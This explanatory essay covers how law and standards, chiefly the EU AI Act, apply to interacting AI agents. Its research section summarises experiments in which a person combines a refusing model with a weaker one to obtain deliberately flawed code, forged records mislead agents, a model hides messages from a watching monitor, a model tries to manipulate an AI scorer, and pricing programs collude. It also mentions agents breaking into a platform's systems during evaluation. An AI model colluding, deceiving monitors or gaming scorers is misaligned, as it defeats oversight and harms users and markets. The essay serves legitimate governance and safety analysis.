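# Legal compliance and multi-agent AI: what laws and standards require when AI agents work together

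## What does it mean to govern AI agents through legal compliance?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, observes the result and plans again. Companies use agents to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system, even if different companies control them. Governing agents through legal compliance means requiring companies to do certain things in advance, such as testing an agent, logging its actions or reporting its failures, and giving someone the power to check that they did. This differs from suing after harm occurs and from trusting companies to follow good practice voluntarily.

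Medicines, aircraft and food all come under rules of this kind, and the regulator can usually identify a product and the company responsible for it. This is harder with AI agents, because an agent can enlist other agents while it works, including some its maker has never seen. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Mila institute in Quebec, Nugteren observes that the drafters of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mainly had individual systems and models in mind.

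### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

Much of the vocabulary for agents working together comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study and released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

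Reid and colleagues treat a repeating loop as the defining feature of an agent. A program that sends a document to a language model once and files the answer is not an agent in their sense, because it has no loop in which to detect that its first attempt failed and try something else. Ordinary software around the model, called the "harness", turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back in. A company can also build stops into the harness, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment above a certain sum. The model, harness and settings can come from different firms. Nugteren gives the example of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, where one party may be responsible for the model, another for the application on top of it, and a third for how a customer has configured it.

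An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. In some existing coding tools, a main agent starts several worker agents, gives each one a piece of the job and combines their results. The workers may all be copies of one design, but each has its own working context and so behaves as a separate agent.

A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, data or authority to another, and a lot can go wrong there. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate summary of the request to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. That assumption is usually correct, but this time the agent buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the handoff had been a form with fixed fields, a blank departure-airport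 field would have prompted a question. Agents pass on authority just as loosely, because an agent that receives a request tends to assume that someone earlier in the chain approved it.

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Two pricing agents that watch each other's prices and adjust their own are coordinating, and so are two agents that edit the same file.

In conversations with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Dealings between companies usually still involved a person on one side. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans negotiate for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for operators such as DHL, mostly with human carriers. But the technical obstacles to replacing these people with agents are shrinking. *Law at the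 Speed of AI* (2026) explains that one common protocol, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data, while another, Agent2Agent, lets agents communicate as peers.

### Who controls what: three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. They distinguish three tiers.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the channels between agents and can switch any of them off. The software company ServiceNow, for example, offers an orchestrator that coordinates specialised agents across a customer's departments. A company can mistakenly believe it is in this tier. If it builds a service agent for human customers and one of them uses her own agent to communicate with it, the system contains an agent that the company does not govern.

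Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules, which the participants may negotiate or a marketplace operator may impose as a condition of entry. Each organisation controls only its own agents. The agreement can set out obligations, how disputes are resolved and who is liable, and the shared infrastructure can enforce message formats, verify identities and monitor all the agents. However, each participant loses the ability to fix problems alone. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's own access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot simply cancel the deal, and its practical recourse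 is the marketplace's dispute process.

In open environments there is no common rule-maker. An agent may not know who another agent's principal is (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts), or even whether it is dealing with an agent. A company can still restrict what its own agent may do and treat every counterparty as potentially hostile. It can also adopt voluntary identity standards, but it cannot make others adopt them, and according to Reid and colleagues no widely trusted issuer of agent identities yet exists. Some identification tools are available. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a merchant and a card issuer recognise that an agent rather than the cardholder made a purchase.

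The tiers classify control, and Reid and colleagues expressly leave legal doctrine to others. A company may be legally responsible for an outcome that it could not have prevented, or not responsible for one that it could have.

### A purchase through three companies' agents

Suppose a manufacturer needs twelve tonnes of steel castings moved from a foundry to its plant by Friday. The manufacturer runs a purchasing agent built by company X. The purchasing agent delegates the transport to a freight agent built and operated by company Y. To get a rate for the route, the freight agent calls a pricing agent built and operated by company Z.

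No person chose that combination. The manufacturer's staff chose X's product, but during the task X's agent picked Y's agent from an online directory, and Y's agent found Z's in the same way. Each company had tested its own agent, but none had tested the three together because they had not been combined until that afternoon.

Now suppose that the purchasing agent marks the job "urgent", meaning by Friday. In Y's system "urgent" is a service class that allows five working days. Z's agent quotes the cheapest carrier in that class, Y's agent books it, and X's agent pays. The castings arrive the following Wednesday, and the production line has stood idle for two days. Each agent did what its maker designed it to do. (Whether agents that are safe alone can do harm together is something researchers have tested by experiment, and the answer does not rest on this story.)

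The same purchase could fall into any of the tiers. If the manufacturer had licensed all three agents and connected them itself, it would have had singular governance and could have defined "urgent" with one instruction. In a freight marketplace with binding terms, the operator could have defined the word for everyone. Instead, the agents interacted in an open environment, and the manufacturer controls one of the three.

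### Duties, liability, standards and guidance

Four instruments might bear on this purchase. People who disagree about whether AI agents are "regulated" are sometimes just talking about different ones.

A company must meet a compliance duty in advance, whether or not anyone is harmed. *United States*, Tam's survey of American rules for the most advanced AI, cites California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any critical incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws apply to developers of frontier models, so they would affect the castings example only indirectly, if one of the three agents ran on a model from such a developer.

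Liability is the obligation to answer for harm after it has occurred. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured party must show that a particular defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Agents make both harder to show because they can produce results that no individual programmed or anticipated, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes. Liability influences conduct beforehand only through fear of a lawsuit, so it has less influence on a company that expects to escape one. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially in the liability of those who develop the underlying models.

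Voluntary standards are published specifications that companies may adopt but are not legally required to follow. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tam counts among the federal government's voluntary safeguards, is also non-binding, but it is a political pledge rather than a technical specification.

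Official guidance is a public authority's account of good practice or of how existing law applies. It creates no new duty, but a company that ignores it risks action by the regulator. On 30 October 2026, four British regulators, for competition, finance, data protection and communications, issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) through their joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026), the regulators' message was that organisations deploying agents remain responsible for complying with existing law.

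Not every official document carries that much weight. The same forum, the DRCF, had published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) in March with a notice that readers should not take it as an indication of any member's current or future policy. A text can also gain weight over time. In October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggested that deployers register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) says that responses to the ICO's call for evidence will shape both its later guidance and a statutory code of practice. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), written by an ICO director, says that the guidance is due in spring 2027 and that companies must be able to demonstrate their compliance with data protection law on an ongoing basis. The statute that the guidance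 will interpret is already binding.

### How a compliance duty changes conduct

Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants. The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk purpose, and high-risk purposes carry the Act's most extensive duties. Those duties have not yet taken effect, but their design is settled enough to show how governing agents through legal compliance works.

The law must first define whom it binds. The Act covers the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Something must also trigger the duty, which under the Act is the purpose the provider intends for the system. The parties must then produce evidence that they complied. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the usual division: the developer may have to test the agent,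 maintain technical documentation and logs, and supply instructions, while the deployer may have to follow those instructions and inform the people affected. Someone must be able to inspect that evidence. Under the Act, this is mainly the job of national market surveillance authorities, which also receive providers' reports of serious incidents. Finally, violations must carry a penalty, which can be a fine that scales with worldwide turnover or an order to withdraw the product.

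Legal requirements should have most of their effect on conduct well before any penalty. A manager who knows that an inspector may demand test results has to commission the test, decide beforehand what counts as failing it, and make sure logging is running before an incident occurs. None of this guarantees a good agent, because a company can carefully document the wrong risks.

In the castings example, the Act's stricter requirements may never be triggered, because buying freight for a factory is not on its high-risk list. Nugteren points out that many agents fall outside the Act's demanding categories and so face minimal requirements. Even if the stricter requirements were triggered, the manufacturer, Y and Z could each produce their own agent's log, but no one has a duty to compare the logs and notice that "urgent" changed meaning as it passed between the agents.

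### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Legislation is the most direct way to make a voluntary standard hard to avoid. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that meets an officially recognised European standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements which the standard covers. A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance some other way, which is usually slower and riskier. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill described in The Regulatory Review, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, identify technical standards for how agents prove who they are to online platforms and otherwise deal with them, although identifying a standard does not make it mandatory.

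Buyers can influence suppliers through the conditions they set for procurement. If a government department accepts bids only from suppliers that hold a certain certificate, a supplier without one loses the sale even though it has broken no law. *New Memo*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, lists procurement standards alongside liability and insurance as ways to encourage responsible behaviour.

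A contract can make a standard binding. The manufacturer could require X to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification and claim damages if X let it lapse, without involving a regulator. Mayer Brown advises companies to use contracts to divide legal duties between developer and deployer, impose technical controls, provide for audits and allocate liability for what an agent does. But a contract generally binds only its parties, so X's contract with the manufacturer would not bind Z.

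A court can also give a standard force by treating it as evidence of reasonable care. A defendant will struggle to explain why it ignored a widely used standard. Following the standard provides a respectable defence, though it can still fail. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American appeal, the court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Tug operators did not generally carry radios, but the court thought they should have. By the same reasoning, a judge might hold that Y ought to have confirmed the delivery date before booking, whatever other freight companies were doing, if confirming it took little effort and the risk was obvious.

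### The combination

One answer to the problem of the castings is that nothing is missing, because a company is responsible for every agent. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, takes this approach: the firms it supervises remain responsible for compliance whether they built the AI system or bought it. Under the same approach, the manufacturer in the example would be responsible for the purchasing agent, Y for the freight agent and Z for the pricing agent.

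That accounts for all three agents, but not obviously for the delay, which came from how they interacted. The Cooperative AI Foundation holds that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of agents that different actors develop and run. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a milder finding from British research by the DRCF, that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a narrower claim, that no technical infrastructure yet allocates liability across organisations in real time. That could be true even if a court could allocate liability well, given two years and all three sets of logs.

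The manufacturer, X, Y and Z all have legal obligations of some kind, but it is unclear which duty applies to the combination and who bears it.

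## Can agents that are safe alone cause harm together?

It matters who bears a duty for agents working together only if they can cause harm that they would not have caused separately. Otherwise, lawmakers could require only that each company test its own agent thoroughly.

A test shows how an agent behaves on inputs its testers chose, but another company's agent will supply different ones. Those inputs may lead a safe agent to take an action it would never have taken alone. Harm can also arise when neither agent changes its behaviour, just as two polite people in a corridor can both step aside and collide. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." A single case of safe agents causing harm together is enough to prove this. It is harder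 to say how often such harm happens, and whether testers could have found the problem by examining one agent.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by whether the agents' goals match and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination is a failure between agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on an American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, each model applied the convention it had learned, and the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The late castings in the earlier example are a similar failure, in which the agents used two meanings of "urgent".

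In this classification, agents with different goals are in conflict, even without open hostility, whenever another available outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Overfishing is a standard example, because every boat gains by taking more today and all of them lose when the fish run out. An agent fishing alone would have no rivals to compete with. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, 15 language models faced this problem in scenarios involving a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

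Collusion is cooperation that is undesirable because it harms others. In 2017, German petrol stations began widely adopting software that adjusted prices based partly on competitors' behaviour. Economists later found that adoption had raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs adapted their strategies to collude, and point out that such programs can learn to collude without their developers intending it. Pricing programs have also colluded in laboratory experiments.

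Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse as agents improve, because in those cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want, and a more capable agent pursues its goal more effectively.

### The combined-models experiment

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked whether someone could misuse two models together for a purpose that neither would serve alone.

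In one test, the researchers tried to get AI models to write code with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that refuses less but often cannot do the programming, and gave each model only the part of the work it was able and willing to do. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting code did its job and contained the flaw.

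Jones and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases. They reported a success rate under 3% for each model alone, although Llama reached 3.3% in a variant where it did both parts of the work itself. Claude 3 Opus alone scored zero, and repeating that test would not have shown its developer what the model made possible in combination with another.

The other pairings are less clear-cut. Mistral 7B, another of the weaker models, produced flawed code in 24% of cases on its own and in about 50% with help from Claude 3 Opus. The pair did worse than either model alone, but Mistral 7B was plainly unsafe to begin with. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is limited because one language model wrote the programming tasks and another marked the answers.

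More importantly for the law, a human adversary devised the plan. The two models did not find each other or decide to cooperate, and neither was acting as an agent in the sense used here. The experiment shows that testing models separately can miss a danger that an attacker can exploit, but not that agents end up causing harm when nobody directs them to. Its success rates also come from models that newer ones have long since replaced.

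### Experiments with newer models

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests a situation closer to ordinary use, in which agents operate a computer as a person would and the user's instructions are harmless. The danger comes from what the agent encounters on the computer or what it does to finish the job. Placing a safety-trained model in a multi-agent framework consistently raised the rate of harmful outcomes compared with the same model working alone. In one framework, CoAct-1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both the orchestrator and the agent that operated the screen, and the harmful-outcome rates were 93.1% and 87.9% in two sets of results.

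Both agents ran on the same model, so a weak partner cannot explain those figures. A plausible explanation is that splitting a task also splits the context. An agent that receives only the instruction to delete a folder is less likely to notice that the job as a whole is harmful. But the two figures are totals and do not show how much of the danger the framework added. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* blames "a fundamental flaw of the multi-agent system itself", after finding high rates in two other frameworks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three frameworks, each with a particular design that someone could improve.

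To measure how much harm comes from combining agents, researchers need to know how the same models behave alone. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) first gave 49 openly hazardous tasks to six models individually, before turning to multi-agent arrangements. Claude, the most cautious of the six, refused only about 59% of the tasks. GPT complied at least partly with about 76%, and DeepSeek complied fully with about 31%. The study's thesis is that delegation amplifies such risks, but its baseline results show that none of the six models was safe alone on these tasks.

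*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) counts a case as harmful only if an agent answers a question correctly when working alone, then gives the attacker's wrong answer after receiving a forged record through another agent. The researchers found this weakness in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two commercial programming tools that delegate between agents by default, and reproduced it in a system of their own. They argue that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, and they expect the problem to get worse because companies save money by delegating work to cheaper, weaker models.

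These newer experiments mostly measure how delegation and false information affect safety. There is less evidence on collusion between language model agents, a topic that Hammond and colleagues described in 2025 as highly under-explored.

### Errors that spread

Agents can fail together even without an attacker or conflicting goals. Suppose a company approves any agent that gets its step right at least 90% of the time. It then runs ten agents in sequence, each right 95% of the time, and nobody checks the work in between. If their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result, the chain produces a correct result only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

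Adding an agent to check the others helps less if they all run on the same model. Suppose a worker agent makes a mistake in 5% of cases and an independent reviewer misses 5% of those mistakes. Mistakes then get through in 0.25% of cases. If the reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the worker, it misses every mistake, and the rate returns to 5%. In an earlier report on agents under one organisation's control, the Gradient Institute calls shared weaknesses of this kind "monoculture collapse". It also warns of conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors and create a false consensus.

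The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, warns that errors can pass from one agent to the next and that agents sharing an underlying model can fail together. It also cautions that evidence from deployed multi-agent systems remains limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research arguing that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system even when no attacker has compromised any of them. That argument shows such failures are possible, but only data from real deployments could show how common they are.

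### From the laboratory to deployment

Several of these results depend on somebody intending harm or asking for misbehaviour. A human planned the misuse in the combined-models experiment, and an attacker forged the record that misled the programming agents. In another experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, researchers asked one model to hide a message for a second model in innocent-looking text while a third watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time. This result measures ability and gives little evidence about whether agents would choose to communicate secretly in ordinary work.

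Other results required no such request, but they came from artificial settings. The experimenters deliberately gave the driving models incompatible conventions. The GovSim models managed an imaginary lake, whereas a real fishery may have quotas and inspectors. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* uses a collection of dangerous situations, so an office should not expect the same 93% rate of harmful outcomes on a normal day.

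One small experiment falls between these groups. Hammond and colleagues trained a model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score, without telling it to cheat. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it had been led to expect another model in that role, and never when it was told that humans would do the scoring.

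The German petrol margins come from a real market, which makes them more persuasive than any simulation, but the pricing software was far simpler than an agent built on a language model. The 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices, also happened in a real market, but the trading programs involved were far simpler than such agents too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while under evaluation. This was a real attack by current agents, but it is a poor example of individually safe agents causing harm together. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) points to misaligned goals and neglect of basic cybersecurity. A member of the panel, which the UN General Assembly established, nevertheless calls for assurance that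 covers "both the AI itself and the system around it".

Artificial tests can also understate a danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testing before release often fails to predict behaviour in use. It cites a study in which models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Interacting agents could therefore do better or worse in real deployments than in experiments. The evidence shows that combinations of agents can fail in ways the individual agents do not, but it is too thin to estimate how often this happens.

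### What testing each agent would have caught

Some experts doubt that multi-agent risk is a separate category. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one comment describes multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. On that view, stronger safeguards in each agent would deal with much of the problem.

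Developers could have found some of the failures above by testing their own models, without involving any other company. Ordinary tests would have shown that the six models in *Delegated Misalignment* carried out hazardous tasks, and that Mistral 7B wrote flawed code on request. Slightly broader tests would have caught more. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* traces its failures to a weakness in the model and not merely to delegation, so a developer could look for that weakness by sending its model false messages that appear to come from another agent. The film-review model would have passed any test in which it expected a human scorer, but failed once its testers mentioned another model.

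*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the available tests, claims that nobody can predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks from evaluations of single agents. That seems too strong if a single-agent evaluation can include simulated counterparts.

But it is right about the driving experiment. A tester in the United States would have watched the American model pull over to the right every time and approved it. The model had no defect on its own; the failure came from its mismatch with another model that the tester had never seen. Similarly, in the freight example, Y's testers would have found nothing wrong with Y's agent unless they knew what "urgent" meant to X's agent or ran the two together.

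Testing every combination is impractical when agents choose their partners during a task. A directory of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 possible pairs, not counting larger groups. A company would have to select the most important combinations, and an obligation to test its own product gives it no reason to do so. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and a law that requires each provider to test its own system can leave that practice unchanged. X, Y and Z could each pass an inspection under such a law even if nobody had run their agents together.

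## What does the EU AI Act require when deployed agents interact?

The EU AI Act includes a duty to examine how AI systems affect one another. The provider of a high-risk system must keep monitoring it after selling it. Under Article 72(2), as currently shown on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this monitoring must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The duty covers only high-risk systems, each provider carries it out alone, and no provider has to comply yet.

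The delay comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. From 2 August 2028 they will also apply to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Both dates are fixed, so companies cannot count on more time if the technical standards arrive late. Article 72 is not in the postponed sections, but it has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

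A system put on the market before its compliance date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent sold in November 2027 could therefore begin dealing with dozens of unfamiliar agents in 2028 and apparently remain outside the rules, as long as its own design stayed the same.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". An agent that books freight or ranks job applicants clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether two linked agents are one system or two. This matters because the Act's duties apply to a system and its provider.

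The company must then determine the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how. The provider assesses the purpose before sale. If that purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, the system is high-risk, even if a person approves every decision. A provider can claim an exemption for some minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory ones, but never for a system that profiles people.

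If a provider presents an agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to rule out a use that the advertising promotes. Companies often sell agents as able to do almost any office job, so this reading could make more agents high-risk than the list of high-risk uses suggests.

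### Linked agents as one system

In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission classifies several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission extends this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless.

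A software company might sell employers four recruitment agents. The first turns each CV into a standard form, the second checks qualifications against the job description, the third ranks the candidates, and the fourth emails the chosen candidates to arrange interviews. Recruitment is a high-risk purpose, but the company might argue that the first agent should be exempt because it does only clerical work. Under the draft, that argument fails because the first agent's output is used in the ranking. The company has a better case for the fourth agent, which acts after the employer has chosen. If the company can genuinely separate that agent from the others, it may stay outside the high-risk rules.

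Treating the agents as one system changes what the company must test. Suppose the first agent leaves the degree field blank whenever it cannot match a foreign university to its list, and the third agent takes a blank to mean that the candidate has no degree. Tested separately, the first agent would be right not to guess and the third would be right to rank graduates higher, but together they push these foreign graduates to the bottom. As the provider of a single high-risk system, the company has to look for that outcome, and it cannot defend itself with a good test report for each agent.

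Lawyers have mostly welcomed the passage. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls it "a particularly helpful signal" as agents and orchestrators spread. Gowling WLG tells businesses that they must assess multi-agent environments "end-to-end". That advice is too broad as a general rule, because the Commission would assess agents together only if they jointly serve a purpose on the high-risk list. Nugteren points out that agents under separate control can create a collective risk without such a shared purpose.

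The passage is also only a proposal. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation was open until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the text a draft in mid-November. As of early December, the Commission appears to have adopted neither this text nor the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25. Other work on agents within the Act's institutions is also at an early stage. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for future advice.

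### Duties before sale

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page covers the risks of one system, and uses "interaction" to describe how the Act's own requirements affect one another. Two related texts widen the provider's duty. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, includes risks from the interaction between a system and "the environment within which it operates". The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of that term, reproduced in Springlex's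 *Article 9 Risk management system*, includes unintended uses that may result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". So a provider that can foresee other companies' agents pushing its own agent into unintended uses must evaluate the danger.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. A misunderstanding over the word "urgent" is such a risk, because a provider can make its agent confirm a delivery date. A price spiral among fifty agents might fall outside Article 9 if no provider could have prevented it by changing its own product.

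According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider's technical documentation must describe how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with hardware and software, "including with other AI systems, that are not part of the AI system itself". It must also describe how the software components build on or feed into each other. For the recruitment agents, this second description would show that the ranking depends on a form filled in by another agent. An inspector who read it would know where to look for a problem with blank fields, but a provider can describe a connection accurately without having tested it.

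Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that cover the system's capabilities, its limits and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. This works well when the provider knows where its product will run, but the provider cannot describe how its agent will behave alongside another agent that does not exist yet.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch it work, override its output and stop it. Stopping an agent is less useful once it has handed part of the job to someone else's agent. In the castings example, if a manager at the manufacturer had stopped X's purchasing agent just after the handoff, Y's freight agent could still have made the booking.

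Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 includes errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems, and is one of the Act's more useful provisions for agents. A ranking agent that treats every blank as a missing degree is arguably not robust, no matter who supplied the form. But the article protects the system's own performance, so an agent could remain accurate and secure while sending messages that mislead the agents it works with.

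### Monitoring, incidents and disclosure

Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on how its system performs so that it can check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The analysis of interaction is part of that check, and *Recital 155* adds that it should cover "other devices and software". Even so, a provider could conclude that its own system complies without investigating whether the agents' interaction hurt anyone. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but Article 72 does not oblige the company behind the other agent to supply any.

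How much analysis is enough will depend largely on Commission guidance, which will include a template for monitoring plans. The Commission must adopt it by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The older text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page, instead required the Commission to set out a template and a list of elements in a binding implementing act by February 2026.

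Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. An employer that connects a ranking agent from one supplier to an interviewing agent from another must follow two sets of instructions, and possibly neither covers the connection.

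Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The link can be indirect, so the duty can cover incidents involving several agents. But the provider still has to work out that its own system probably contributed, and the evidence may be on another company's servers.

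Since 2 August 2026, Article 50, on transparency, has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers many more agents than the other duties do.

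In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission applied the disclosure duty to agents. Nugteren reports that if a provider cannot reliably determine whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such interaction is likely. The Commission issued the final guidelines in July. But Article 50 gives people no general right to learn how many agents were involved. A customer who chats with one agent may not know that it passed her question to three others, one of which rewrote the answer.

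### When a company connects other firms' agents

The recruitment case was easy because one company sold all four agents. An employer might instead take general office agents from three suppliers, none of which meant its product for recruitment, and use them to rank candidates. The employer would then take on the duties of a provider under Article 25(1), which applies to a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk.

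In return, it gains rights against its suppliers. The original provider must cooperate with the new one. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this includes providing information about "known limitations and failure modes" and technical access for testing. That is close to what a company needs to test other firms' agents together. However, a supplier has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious suppliers have a reason to write that into their terms.

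Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for use in it. Both parties must agree on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

This works when somebody has planned the combination. But the ranking agent might find a reference-checking agent in an online directory and ask it about a candidate. If the second agent counts as a service "used" in the high-risk system, the two companies need a written agreement before the first question, and it is unclear whether standard terms of service would be enough. If it does not count, the reference-checking company owes the provider no information, even though its agent's answer may decide who gets the job.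 The forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 could settle this.

### The castings again

In the castings example, X's purchasing agent, Y's freight agent and Z's pricing agent are all AI systems under the Act. X, Y and Z are their providers. The manufacturer is the deployer of X's agent, and Y and Z deploy their own.

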